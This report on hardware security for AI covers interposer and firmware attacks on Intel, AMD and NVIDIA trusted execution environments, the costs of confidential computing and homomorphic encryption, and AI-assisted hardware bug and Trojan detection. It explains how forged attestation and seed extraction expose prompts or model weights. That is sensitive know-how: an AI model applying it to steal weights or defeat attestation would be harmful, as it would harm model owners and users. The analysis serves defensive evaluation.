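The attack still takes some skill, because the interposer intercepts only one of the server's 16 memory channels and the attacker has to change the operating system to place the right data on that channel. This requires administrator rights, which an operator has but a visiting technician may not. Sources disagree about how long the attack takes, though both estimates would fit into a maintenance visit. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives about 15 minutes. A press report quoted by Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure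 Enclaves*, gives three minutes.

The damage was worse on Intel's processors. Sakurai explains that SGX and TDX keep their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can observe them in use. On AMD's Zen 5, Chuang and colleagues stole signing keys from encryption software running in a confidential VM, but they don't report obtaining the chip's own attestation key. These processors hide the VM's ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from a device attached to the memory's wiring, so the attack still worked.

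### How TEE.fail reached AI workloads

Checking that a rented server will keep a model private usually depends on two attestation reports, one from the CPU and one from the GPU. TEE.fail defeated this check without breaking the GPU.

Each Intel processor has a certification key, which is used to certify the keys that sign its reports. Chuang and colleagues stole a certification key from a machine with Intel's best security rating, "UpToDate". They could then sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. According to the Ritual employee's analysis, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest trust level.

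The GPU's report was genuine but came from a different computer. NVIDIA's report doesn't show which virtual machine (VM) is using the GPU. Normally, the checking program inside the VM makes up for this, because the CPU's report verifies that program. An attacker who can forge the CPU's report can therefore present a GPU report from another computer.

Chuang and colleagues tested this on dstack, a tool from Phala Network for running software in TDX. A program for hosting notebooks and a front end for a language model both passed NVIDIA's check while running without any TEE. The operator of such a service could read every prompt, even though users would see apparent proof that the prompts were hidden from everyone. If the model were private, the key service would also release the key that decrypts its weights.

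The stolen key is also useful far from the server it came from. A thief could buy an Intel server, extract its key at home, and copy a company's encrypted weights from cloud storage. With a forged report, the thief could ask the company's key service for the decryption key. If the service accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor, guards at the company's data centre can't prevent the theft.

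### A software attack on AMD's Milan processors

Shen and Qin attacked Milan, the third generation of AMD's EPYC server processors and the first with SEV-SNP. Their attack needs no interposer, but the attacker must control the server's software and be able to rewrite the flash chip that stores its firmware. Shen and Qin rewrote the chip through the BMC.

Milan's attestation keys come from a 256-bit root seed stored in fuses, tiny links that the chip can burn but never restore. The chip hashes this seed repeatedly to get a different secret for each firmware version. In simplified form,

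secret for version v = root seed hashed 255 − v times.

Version 3's secret is therefore the seed hashed 252 times. Hashing it once more gives the secret for version 2, but nobody can reverse the hash to get the secret for version 4. If attackers break old firmware, they can forge reports only for that version and earlier ones. Customers can protect themselves by insisting on a newer version.

This protection fails if someone obtains the root seed. Shen and Qin first used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. Milan checks the signature on encrypted firmware but not the result of decrypting it, so they manipulated the decryption key to make the security processor run their own code. AMD can't correct the start-up code built into the chip, and Milan still accepts the old firmware, so AMD had raised the firmware's version number, which should have contained the damage.

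Software on the security processor can recover the seed because it can burn the seed's fuses, even though it can't read them. If burning a bit changes the chip's key, that bit was 0, and if the key stays the same, it was already 1. Repeating this for each bit reveals the whole seed. In a second method, the researchers burn in their own public key so that the chip accepts their firmware as version 255. The formula then applies zero hashes, which gives them the seed itself.

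A stolen seed lets an attacker forge an attestation report for any firmware version, including ones AMD hasn't released, and so receive a customer's secrets. Updating the firmware doesn't restore trust in that chip. The seed doesn't decrypt the memory of a running VM, which has its own random key.

This attack undermines SEV-SNP's main purpose more directly than TEE.fail does. SEV-SNP is supposed to keep out disloyal administrators and intruders with the same rights, but they can use Shen and Qin's method without entering the building. Researchers had previously extracted such seeds from AMD chips by disturbing the supply voltage, which requires opening the server.

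AMD replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack depends on the flaw disclosed earlier. This is a weak answer, because the version system exists to limit the harm from old flaws and the new attack defeats it. The first step doesn't work on the Zen 4 and Zen 5 generations, which also check the decrypted firmware. Until AMD offers a fix, customers with valuable models should refuse reports from Milan processors.

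Other software attacks do not target the keys. In BadAML, the operator hides code in the tables that describe a server's hardware to the VM's operating system. The VM runs this code, which can then access the VM's protected memory. TDX can include the tables in its measurements, but the Ritual employee found that Google published no signed values to compare them with. Side channels also remain, and *TDXRay* (2026) examines which signals a host can still observe under TDX.

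### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD say that their TEEs were never meant to stop interposers. Intel (2025) did not plan to assign WireTap and Battering RAM an official vulnerability number. It cites a 2021 paper in which it had already disclosed that its memory encryption offers "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against physical attackers. Intel kept this position after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also announces no planned mitigations. NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on these same CPUs to protect the VM, so it has the same weakness.

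Schneier, a well-known security writer, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Manufacturers exclude physical attacks in their technical documents, so he is wrong about the official threat model, but he fairly describes what many buyers believe they are getting. Ars Technica's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes assurances that nobody can view or alter protected data, even on a server whose operating system is fully compromised. A customer could easily take this to mean that they don't need to trust the server's operator, even though the operator can open the server.

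How much the exclusion matters depends on who the customer is afraid of. It matters least for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* notes that such a company has a contract and can sue. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control, according to the Ritual employee. An interposer attack there would need several people's cooperation and would probably leave traces. The TEE still protects this customer against hacked administrator accounts and other tenants, which are more common worries.

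The exclusion matters much more when the operator is unknown or has something to gain. Some blockchain-based networks let anyone offer a server and rely on attestation to stop the owner from cheating. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join the test version of one such network, Secret Network, and received the secret from which it derives its keys. An AI service that runs on strangers' GPUs has the same weakness. Flashbots, which runs TEE services for traders who distrust each other, cites hospitals that pool patient records to train a model as another example.

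An attack that takes $1,000 of equipment matters most to a developer that installs its model on a customer's premises, because the customer needs to succeed only once to copy the weights. The price of the equipment would not deter a customer from copying a model that cost millions to train.

A government agency with legal power over the cloud provider may not need an interposer, and physical security won't keep it out. The Ritual employee points out that in 2023 US authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and can forbid the recipient from telling anyone.

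### Which repairs would work?

The most thorough repair is encryption that varies with each write, so that the same value never produces a recognisable ciphertext. Intel's earlier SGX for consumer processors worked this way, but it could protect at most 512 MB, while the server version supports up to 1 TB. To vary the encryption, the CPU needs extra data for each piece of memory. If every 64 bytes had an 8-byte counter, 1 TB of memory would need another 128 GB for counters, which the CPU would also have to fetch and protect. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption of existing processors through an update. Sakurai doesn't expect a hardware fix soon.

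Programmers can partly imitate this in software. TEE.fail, as quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's blog, suggests adding a 64-bit counter with a random starting value to each 64 bits of data before encryption. This doubles the memory required, which is too much for a whole model but acceptable for a signing key. The change wouldn't help with Intel's own attestation software unless Intel rewrote that software.

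Integrity protection stores a check code with the data so that the CPU can detect unauthorised changes. Intel recommends this mode against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM, and offers it on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. The mode doesn't stop TEE.fail, which uses a passive device that changes nothing. It may also fail against a better active device. The check code shows only that the CPU wrote the data to that location at some point, so an attacker could copy both the data and its code and restore them later. The security company Fortanix reported a potential attack of this kind, and Intel considers it out of scope too.

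Chipmakers can also put the memory inside the processor's package, as GPUs do with HBM, which leaves no slot for an interposer. De Meulemeester and colleagues regard this and stronger encryption as the two principled solutions, but note that integrated memory is inflexible and limited in size.

Binding GPU reports to virtual machines would stop attackers from borrowing a report. The GPU could sign a fingerprint of the key it shares with a particular VM, and the key service could check for the same fingerprint in the CPU's report. This is worth doing, but it probably wouldn't have stopped TEE.fail. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could connect a real GPU to an unprotected computer and forge a CPU report with the matching fingerprint. The weights would pass through that computer on their way to the GPU.

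The remaining proposals leave the flaw in place and are meant to prove that the server is somewhere safe. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) combines the CPU's report with one from the server's TPM, the security chip that records what ran at start-up. The cloud provider issues a certificate for the TPM, and the VM includes a fingerprint of the TPM's key in the CPU's report. The customer then checks that both reports describe the same machine. The prototype uses Intel TDX on Google Cloud. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks some of the measurements the method needs.

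This catches an operator who combines reports from two machines. It seems weaker against someone with a stolen Intel key, because Flashbots' description of the design assumes that the CPU's evidence is trustworthy. Someone who can forge the CPU's report might rent a real cloud server and insert that server's TPM fingerprint into the report.

TEE Anchor is simpler and handles this case better. Every processor has a unique identifier, which the manufacturer's certificate ties to its attestation key. An organisation such as a cloud provider or bank signs a certificate for the identifier of each machine it controls. The customer compares this identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. A key stolen from a server in someone's garage fails this check because it is tied to that server's identifier, which the organisation never signed. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds,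 compared with 300 to 550 milliseconds for a TPM's signature. The difference hardly matters for a model that runs for days after one check, but the method is easier to adopt because it doesn't need a TPM.

Intel has a similar scheme for its processors, called Platform Ownership Endorsements. Its identifier changes when the owner resets the machine, so an old endorsement no longer applies once the provider has reset a server and sold it. AMD can give registered cloud providers their own signing keys, but Shen and Qin explain that the ordinary attestation key protects these keys on their way to the chip. On Milan, they may therefore be no safer than that key. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project, keeps a shared public register of processors and their locations. Its members may inspect a machine in person, and a majority must approve each entry.

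For now, customers of large clouds should ask for an endorsement of this kind and configure their key service to reject any processor without one. This blocks the thief with a server at home, but not an insider at the endorsed data centre. It also requires the customer to trust the provider's physical security, which many hoped a TEE would make unnecessary. An endorsement also fails against the Milan attack, since a seed stolen from an endorsed chip can be used to produce reports with an endorsed identifier. Proof of location wouldn't protect a developer whose model runs on a customer's premises, because the customer is the person most likely to attack the server.

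## What does hardware protection cost?

Confidential computing, the use of TEEs to protect a model while it runs, reduces how much text a GPU server can produce by about 1% to 40%. Most of that variation comes from the software that runs the model rather than the chips. Fully homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the processor with the data, but still makes a language model roughly 10,000 times slower.

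### Where confidential computing loses time

In confidential mode, a GPU does its arithmetic at almost full speed. The delays arise where data and commands enter or leave the chip.

Asad and Grunseid measured these delays on the B200, a data-centre GPU of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Only about one CPU core at a time encrypts the data sent to each GPU, so the link carried 3.5 to 10 GB per second, compared with 51.6 in ordinary mode. At those speeds, loading the 140 GB of Llama 3 70B takes 14 to 40 seconds instead of about 3. This hardly matters for a server that runs one model for days, but a service that keeps swapping models has the delay at every swap.

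The CPU also has to start each operation on the GPU, and in confidential mode it sends the command through an encrypted channel. Starting an operation this way took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. The added time is the same however much work the operation involves, so it matters less when steps are longer. An extra 50 microseconds, for example, would lengthen a 1-millisecond step by 5% but a 10-millisecond step by only 0.5%. Larger models and busier servers have longer steps, so encryption usually slows them by a smaller percentage.

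When the serving engine vLLM ran a model with 9 billion weights, the CPU started about 185 operations for each round of new tokens. At 12 extra microseconds each, that adds 2.2 milliseconds, close to the measured increase in time per round from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Throughput fell by a third.

The remedy is a CUDA graph, a recording of many operations that the CPU can start with a single command. In an artificial test with 181 operations per step, confidential mode made each step 141% longer without a graph and 4% longer with one. The 12 microseconds are a minimum. Without a graph, the extra time in that test works out to about 20 microseconds per operation, and each command took about 31 microseconds on a server with eight GPUs.

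Encrypted traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. On the B200, encryption slowed NVLink connections by 11 to 18% and increased the time for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. At best, an operator can reduce the traffic, for example by using fewer GPUs. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, on eight GPUs and then on four. Confidential mode reduced throughput by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four, and four GPUs produced 94% as much text as eight.

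### Three studies, three answers

Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, tested CPUs and GPUs for *Confidential LLM Inference*, with hardware and other support from Intel. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented one H100 from Google Cloud for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. The table compares their results with those for the B200. All losses are relative to the same work in ordinary mode.

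| Study | Hardware | Model | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One Intel Xeon CPU, SGX or TDX | Llama 2 | 1,024 tokens in, 128 out | 5 to 11% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100, AMD CPU | Llama 2 7B | Various batch and input sizes | 4 to 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Mistral 7B | 10 requests per second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Qwen3 30B | 5 requests per second | 17% |
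| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, stock software | Qwen3 8B | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34 to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, tuned software | Qwen2.5 72B | 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once, 2,048 tokens out | 1.5 or 3% |

The worst result came from SGLang, another open-source serving engine. SGLang normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the next step has to wait for the copy, so the GPU was busy only 57% of the time instead of 74%. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker thread, which cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.7 to 5.6 milliseconds, the same as in ordinary mode.

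The stock and tuned rows for a single B200 use different models, and the larger model would have had a smaller slowdown even without tuning. But the time per token shows that the software change accounts for most of the improvement. Untuned software also causes a proportionally larger slowdown on a faster GPU, because the same fixed delay is added to a shorter step.

It's unclear why Wang and colleagues' H100 lost at least twice as much as the one in the ETH study, because they didn't measure where the time went. Differences in serving software seem the most likely explanation. Wang and colleagues also report the losses as 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide by the confidential result instead of the ordinary one. Those figures show how much more hardware an operator needs to serve the same users.

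Their reported increases in delay, 22% and 28%, mostly reflect a longer queue. Requests to Mistral 7B arrived at 10 per second, but in a separate test the server could finish only about 1.5 per second, so the average wait for the first token was nearly five minutes even in ordinary mode. When the researchers instead kept a fixed number of requests running, Mistral's answers took 12 to 16% longer.

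Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company that benefits if customers believe the performance loss is small. Their method is sound because they ran both modes on the same machine with the same disks, and they also published the poor results for stock software. But specialists achieved the 1 to 3% loss with patched software and long answers. When they limited MiniMax-M2.7's answers to 256 tokens on eight GPUs, the loss rose to 14%. They put the training overhead at 10 to 13%, but that range excludes a run with 8-bit numbers in which each step took 24% longer.

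An operator who hasn't tested their own setup should probably plan for the 15 to 25% of extra capacity that Wang and colleagues recommend, and treat 3% as a target.

### Delay, price and effort

Hardware protection makes users wait longer and reduces the operator's throughput. With stock software and 64 simultaneous requests, it raised the B200's time to produce the first token from 259 to 409 milliseconds, and the time for each later token from 5.5 to 8.3 milliseconds. Few users would notice the delay, but the operator would notice the 39% loss of throughput, because it means buying 64% more GPUs to serve the same number of users.

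Running the model on a CPU avoids the need for an expensive GPU. The ETH researchers compared the price per token of Llama 2 7B on a rented Intel server with TDX and on an H100 in confidential mode. For small batches, the GPU was up to twice as expensive, because the customer pays for a fast chip and leaves much of it idle. At 128 requests per batch, the prices were about equal. With longer inputs, the GPU became competitive at smaller batch sizes. At four requests per batch, it was 86% more expensive than the CPU, but 10% cheaper when the input length was doubled.

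A CPU TEE is therefore the cheaper choice for a small model with short inputs and few simultaneous users, such as an internal tool that sorts confidential documents. The advantage disappears when the model needs more than one processor. Across two CPUs, TDX lost 12 to 24%, and SGX's overhead reached 230% because its software placed data in the wrong processor's memory. Rental prices change quickly, so the break-even point from 2025 is only a rough guide.

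SGX and TDX differ more in engineering effort than in speed. For SGX, the researchers had to list the program's trusted files and work around system functions that the supporting software didn't fully provide. TDX was much easier because it let them use ordinary Linux, but the customer has to trust a complete operating system and set up disk encryption.

Confidential mode also turns off the GPU's performance counters, which makes it harder for engineers to find out why a model is slow. It prevents network cards from exchanging data directly with GPU memory. The ETH researchers cite a maximum of 3 GB per second between confidential machines, compared with 40 GB per second in ordinary mode, which is a serious obstacle for a model that needs several servers. Older and cheaper GPUs such as the A100 have no confidential mode, so they can't be used for this kind of protection.

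### Computing without decrypting

A TEE has to decrypt the data inside the chip, so a flaw in the chip can expose it. With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the server calculates on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer. Only the client has the key, so an interposer on the server's memory would record only data that an attacker couldn't read.

A toy version shows the principle. Suppose the secret key is 1,234 and all results wrap around at one million. To encrypt 3, the client multiplies it by 100 and adds a little random noise, which gives 301. The client then picks a random number, a = 417, and calculates

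b = 301 + 417 × 1,234 = 514,879.

The server receives only a and b. Without the noise, anyone who knew the contents of a few messages could work out the key. Encrypting 5 in the same way, with a noise of 2 and a = 652, gives b = 805,070.

To add the two numbers, the server adds the two values of a and the two values of b, which gives 1,069 and, after wrapping around, 319,949. The client subtracts 1,069 × 1,234, wraps around again and gets 803. Dividing by 100 gives 8.03, which rounds to 8.

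Multiplication is harder. The client decrypts each number by calculating b − a × key, so the server has to multiply two such expressions without knowing the key. This produces three numbers instead of two, and the server needs an encrypted form of the key to reduce them to two again. The hidden result is 301 × 502 = 151,102, or about 15.11 after dividing by 100 twice. The error has grown from 0.03 to 0.11, and the result uses far more of the available million than either input did. The server divides by 100 after the multiplication to keep the number small, but this also shrinks the range from a million to 10,000, so the range runs out after a few multiplications.

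The server then has to bootstrap, which restores the range by running the decryption procedure on the encrypted number without the server seeing the result. The settings in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) allow 13 multiplications in a row between bootstraps. Each bootstrap took 0.37 seconds on an H100, about a thousand times as long as one multiplication.

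### Why language models are so expensive to encrypt

Real schemes such as CKKS, which most of this research uses, pack thousands of numbers into one encrypted object and process them together. Even so, a language model needs billions of multiplications per token. *Cerium* (2025), a framework for this kind of computation, describes encrypted Llama 3 8B as a "terabyte-scale" workload, although the model's unencrypted weights take only 16 GB.

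CKKS can only add and multiply, while a language model also needs exponentials, divisions and square roots. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces each of these functions with a polynomial that is accurate over a limited range of inputs. A wider range needs a longer polynomial, which means more multiplications and more bootstraps. The unusually large values that make some bit flips so harmful also widen the range the polynomial has to cover. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reduces these values with rotations, much as Rotated Robustness does.

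Researchers disagree about which part is slowest, because it depends on the implementation. Kanpak and Unat find that bootstraps take the most time. In *MOAI* (2026), each layer of Llama 3 8B took about 24 seconds per token, and multiplying by the weights took three quarters of that.

Choosing the next token is also difficult, because the choice must stay hidden from the server. In most systems, the client decrypts the scores, picks a token and sends it back encrypted, so it has to stay online. Kanpak and Unat's server instead chooses the token under encryption by processing every token in the vocabulary.

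### The newest results

The most recent measurement, from November 2026, is in *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which presents software that automatically divides the work among GPUs. The paper measures only how long the model takes to read a prompt. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) measures the writing of an answer, using an encrypted KV cache to avoid repeating earlier work.

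| Study | Model | Hardware | Reading the prompt | Each new token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | One H100 | 94.5 s | Not measured |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Eight H100s | 25.3 s | Not measured |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | One H100 | 366 s | Not measured |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | GPU | – | Under 100 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 s | 33 s |
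| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | One H100 | 4,630 s | 544 s |

Fan and colleagues used prompts of 128 tokens, as did You and colleagues. Park and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens but encrypted only the last 128, which suits a private question about a public document.

Kanpak and Unat's result looks poor for such a small model, but keeping the client offline isn't the main reason, since letting the client choose each token would have saved only 2.2% of the server's time. Faster software could probably help a great deal, as You et al. ran a bootstrap in just 19 milliseconds on an H100, though with different settings.

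For comparison, the B200 in ordinary mode produced a token of Qwen3 8B every 5.5 milliseconds for each of 64 simultaneous requests. At 100 seconds per token, an encrypted answer of 200 tokens would take more than five hours instead of about one second. This slowdown of about 18,000 times is in line with the four orders of magnitude that Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) give in *SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*. The difference in price is probably larger, because the ordinary server produced about 11,000 tokens per second in total, roughly a million times the encrypted rate, although the two figures come from different GPUs.

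Al Badawi and colleagues also found that only 20% of the implementations they surveyed ran a standard, unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted.

### Chips for encrypted computing

Specialized chips could narrow the gap. In February 2026 Intel demonstrated Heracles, which performed homomorphic operations 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core Xeon CPU, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it*. In the demonstration, a voter's query to check an encrypted ballot took 14 microseconds on Heracles and 15 milliseconds on the Xeon, according to daily.dev's *Intel's Heracles chip speeds up FHE computing*.

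The 5,000-fold gain is relative to a CPU, while the language-model results above already come from GPUs, which are much faster than CPUs at this work. The gain therefore doesn't show that the 10,000-fold slowdown is nearly solved. Intel's demonstration didn't include a language model, and ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* describes the chip as a proof of concept.

Researchers at Kyoto University have also built a working chip for the slowest step of another scheme, TFHE (Matsuoka and Sato, 2026, *YATA*). They compress the keys for this step because fetching them from memory is the main bottleneck. A chip for encrypted language models would face the same problem on a larger scale.

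### Splitting the secret between computers

Secure multi-party computation doesn't need trusted chips and avoids most of FHE's heavy arithmetic. It splits each number into random parts, as masking does, but gives the parts to different computers. The computers can add numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and functions such as softmax need many rounds of messages.

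Fan and colleagues note that such systems can run fairly large models while hiding the user's input from the provider and the provider's weights from the user. But the parties must stay online and exchange large amounts of data, and some designs fail if two of the servers secretly cooperate. The method therefore suits a few organisations that already work together, such as hospitals with a shared model, better than it suits a public chatbot.

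### Which method suits which workload?

For a large language model with many users, confidential GPUs are the only practical choice of the three. Even an untuned server loses less than half its throughput. The main remaining objection is the need to trust the chip makers and whoever has physical access to the machine. A small model with few users can run more cheaply in a CPU TEE.

FHE makes sense for small calculations on very sensitive data when no trusted hardware is available and a wait of seconds or minutes is acceptable, such as checking a ballot or perhaps classifying a short medical record with a small model. It can't replace a TEE when the model itself is the secret. In Fan and colleagues' system, the server holds the weights in readable form, so a cloud provider could copy them. They also assume that the server follows the agreed procedure. A dishonest server could run a different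 model without the user noticing.

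## Can AI help protect hardware?

The clearest evidence that AI helps protect hardware comes from work done before a chip is made, when engineers can still fix the design cheaply. Language models have found dozens of real bugs in open-source processors, as well as a serious flaw in server firmware that had gone unnoticed for 18 years. There is less evidence that AI can find hardware Trojans in unfamiliar chips, or detect attacks on running machines without too many false alarms.

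### How a neural network looks for Trojans

Engineers describe a chip in code, which software translates into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. Either can be represented as a graph. GNN4TJ, a Trojan detector from 2021, uses a data-flow graph, in which each node is a signal, a constant or an operation such as AND, and arrows show which values depend on which others. A Trojan's trigger might appear as a comparison that depends on many signals but affects only one other node.

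Yasaei, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks*, describe how an extended version analyses such a graph. Each node starts with a list of 300 numbers that encodes its type. The network then mixes each node's numbers with those of its neighbours. In simplified form,

new numbers = f(W × average over the node and its neighbours),

where W is a matrix learned in training and f sets negative values to zero. After two rounds, a node's numbers reflect everything up to two connections away. The network keeps the 80% of nodes that it scores as most relevant, condenses them into one list of 200 numbers, and uses this list to classify the whole design as clean or infected. It doesn't need a clean copy of the design for comparison.

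The researchers collected 132 designs, 85 of them with Trojans, mostly based on a public collection called Trust-Hub. To test the network on a new circuit, they removed every version of that circuit from the training data. The network found 97% of the infected designs, and 92% of the designs it flagged contained a Trojan. On netlists, which are larger and more detailed, the figures were 84% and 91%. The training data may still have included some of the same Trojans, because the researchers had copied several from one circuit into others.

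The 92% also depends on the unusually high share of infected designs. If the network's rates held across the whole collection, it would falsely flag about 7 of the 47 clean designs, or 15%. A company that buys mostly clean designs would therefore get far more false alarms than true ones.

### Unfamiliar circuits

Trust-Hub often contains several versions of the same circuit that differ mainly in their Trojan, so a detector can score well by recognising the circuit rather than the Trojan. In *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect using 16 netlists based on five circuits. Of the 49,124 gates in these netlists, 340 belonged to Trojans. The results below are for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

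| What the training data included | Trojan gates found | Clean gates flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Other gates from the same netlist | 85% | 0.06% |
| Other versions of the same circuit | 57% | 0.11% |
| No version of the circuit | 39% | 0.31% |

Even a 0.31% false alarm rate would mean about 3,100 false alarms on a real chip with a million gates. Five circuits are too few for a general estimate, and the share of Trojan gates found in an unfamiliar circuit varied from 7% to over 90%. The study didn't test graph neural networks. GNN4TJ's tests avoided the problem of testing on familiar circuits by leaving whole circuits out of training, but they also covered only five.

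*ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) presents a method that needs no labelled examples and works on much larger designs. It rewrites the design using only AND gates and inverters, learns which connections are typical of that design, and ranks the gates by how unusual their connections are. On average, the top 10% of the ranking contained 60% of the Trojan gates, compared with 8% for a graph neural network given the same data.

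The largest design had 9.87 million nodes, including 171 Trojan gates, and the top 10% of the ranking contained 90% of them. But this top 10% is almost a million gates, or about 6,400 for each Trojan gate in it. Engineers can use the ranking to decide where to start, and one correct find might lead them to the rest, but they couldn't inspect the whole list by hand. The paper also reports exactly 90% for all six of the larger designs, which is surprisingly uniform, so an independent test would be useful. Unlike the Trust-Hub circuits, real chips contain built-in test circuits that can look as unusual as a Trojan, so they may produce more false alarms.

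### Language models that read hardware code

Most hardware flaws are accidental, and language models can look for them by reading the design's code. *SecRTL-Bench* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 413 flaws in open-source designs such as processors, encryption circuits and roots of trust. Agents running GPT-6.1 Sol had inserted the flaws, and simulations confirmed that each one broke a security rule. The models had to detect, locate and repair each flaw, with access to a catalogue of known hardware weaknesses. The overall score, out of 100, combines the three tasks.

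| Model | Detection rate | Flaws repaired | Repaired when told the type and location | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 74% | 71% | 98% | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75% | 63% | 96% | 51 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69% | 61% | 93% | 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 43% | 97% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 26% | 73% | 20 |

Four of these five models could repair almost any flaw when told what it was and where, so the main difficulty is locating the flaw exactly. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best at detecting that something was wrong, but it rarely identified the right lines.

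The detection rates are hard to interpret because they cover the flawed designs and 270 clean ones together, with no separate figure for false alarms. If the rate is the share of correct answers, a model that called every design flawed would score 60%, and Claude could have scored 91% while wrongly flagging up to 23% of the clean designs. The flaws are also artificial, and 331 of the 413 involve a single line.

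Real bugs provide better evidence. *VSpector* (Jia, You et al., 2026) used the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash to check two open-source processors, CVA6 and XiangShan, against the official documents for RISC-V, the instruction set they implement. The system extracts individual rules from the documents, finds the code that should implement each rule, and asks the model whether the code breaks it. Two further reviews check for exceptions elsewhere in the documents and for misreadings of the code.

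One rule requires the processor to ignore certain unused bits in the input to an instruction that deletes a virtual machine's outdated address translations. XiangShan included two of these bits in a comparison, so if software set either one, the outdated translations stayed in use. Software is supposed to leave the bits at zero, so the bug would rarely matter, and running ordinary programs would be unlikely to reveal it.

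VSpector checked 5,685 rules and flagged 1,083 possible violations. The reviews reduced these to 217, and two of the researchers inspected each one by hand. They confirmed 148, so about one report in three was a false alarm, which is manageable for a team that knows the processor. The confirmed violations came from 73 separate bugs, 42 of them new. Developers have fixed 19 of the new bugs and confirmed another 11. The computing cost was $909, so the researchers' time was probably the larger expense.

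The usual automated alternative is fuzzing, which runs large numbers of generated programs on a simulated processor and compares the results with those of a reference simulator. Jia and colleagues ran a fuzzer on each processor for 24 hours, which is a short run. It found four bugs that VSpector had missed but none of the 42 new bugs, partly because the reference simulators leave out some of the functions involved. Fuzzing without a language model still finds new bugs. *SimFuzz* (2026) reports 14 in three open-source processors, found by varying programs that had triggered earlier bugs.

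Language models can also make fuzzing more effective. *When Fuzzing Meets Understanding* (2026) describes a model that writes test programs for parts of the code that earlier tests hadn't reached or where bugs had been common. In tests on three processors, it covered more of the code and detected more bugs than established fuzzers.

Firmware is an even easier target because it is ordinary software. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw that an internal research model found in EDK II, the open-source code on which most server firmware is based. According to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026), a Google system based on Gemini had flagged the same flaw in May, about four months earlier. Google's engineers then used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system with Secure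 Boot still on. To exploit it, an attacker has to have network access to the server while it boots from the network, which happens mainly when an operator installs or reinstalls the server.

### Comparing a finished chip with its design

A chip made from a clean design can still contain a Trojan if someone changed the layout on its way to the factory or at the factory itself. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner and colleagues (2023) tested whether inspectors could find such changes. One team altered the layouts of four chips before manufacture. The other photographed the finished chips with an electron microscope and compared the pictures with the original layouts, one standard cell at a time. A standard cell is a ready-made block of a few transistors that performs a simple logical operation.

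The smallest features on the four chips ranged from 90 to 28 nanometres. Electronics For You reports that the inspectors found every change on the three chips with larger features, but had trouble at 28 nanometres, where a speck of dirt could hide a row of cells. They examined more than 1.5 million cells and had about 500 false alarms, or one per 3,000 cells. A person could check 500 cells in a day or two, but at the same false-alarm rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce over 300,000 false alarms.

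The comparison used conventional image processing. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, suggested in innovations report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* that machine learning could probably find the changes they had missed. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) describes related work that neural networks already do, such as SEM2GDS, which converts microscope images into chip layouts.

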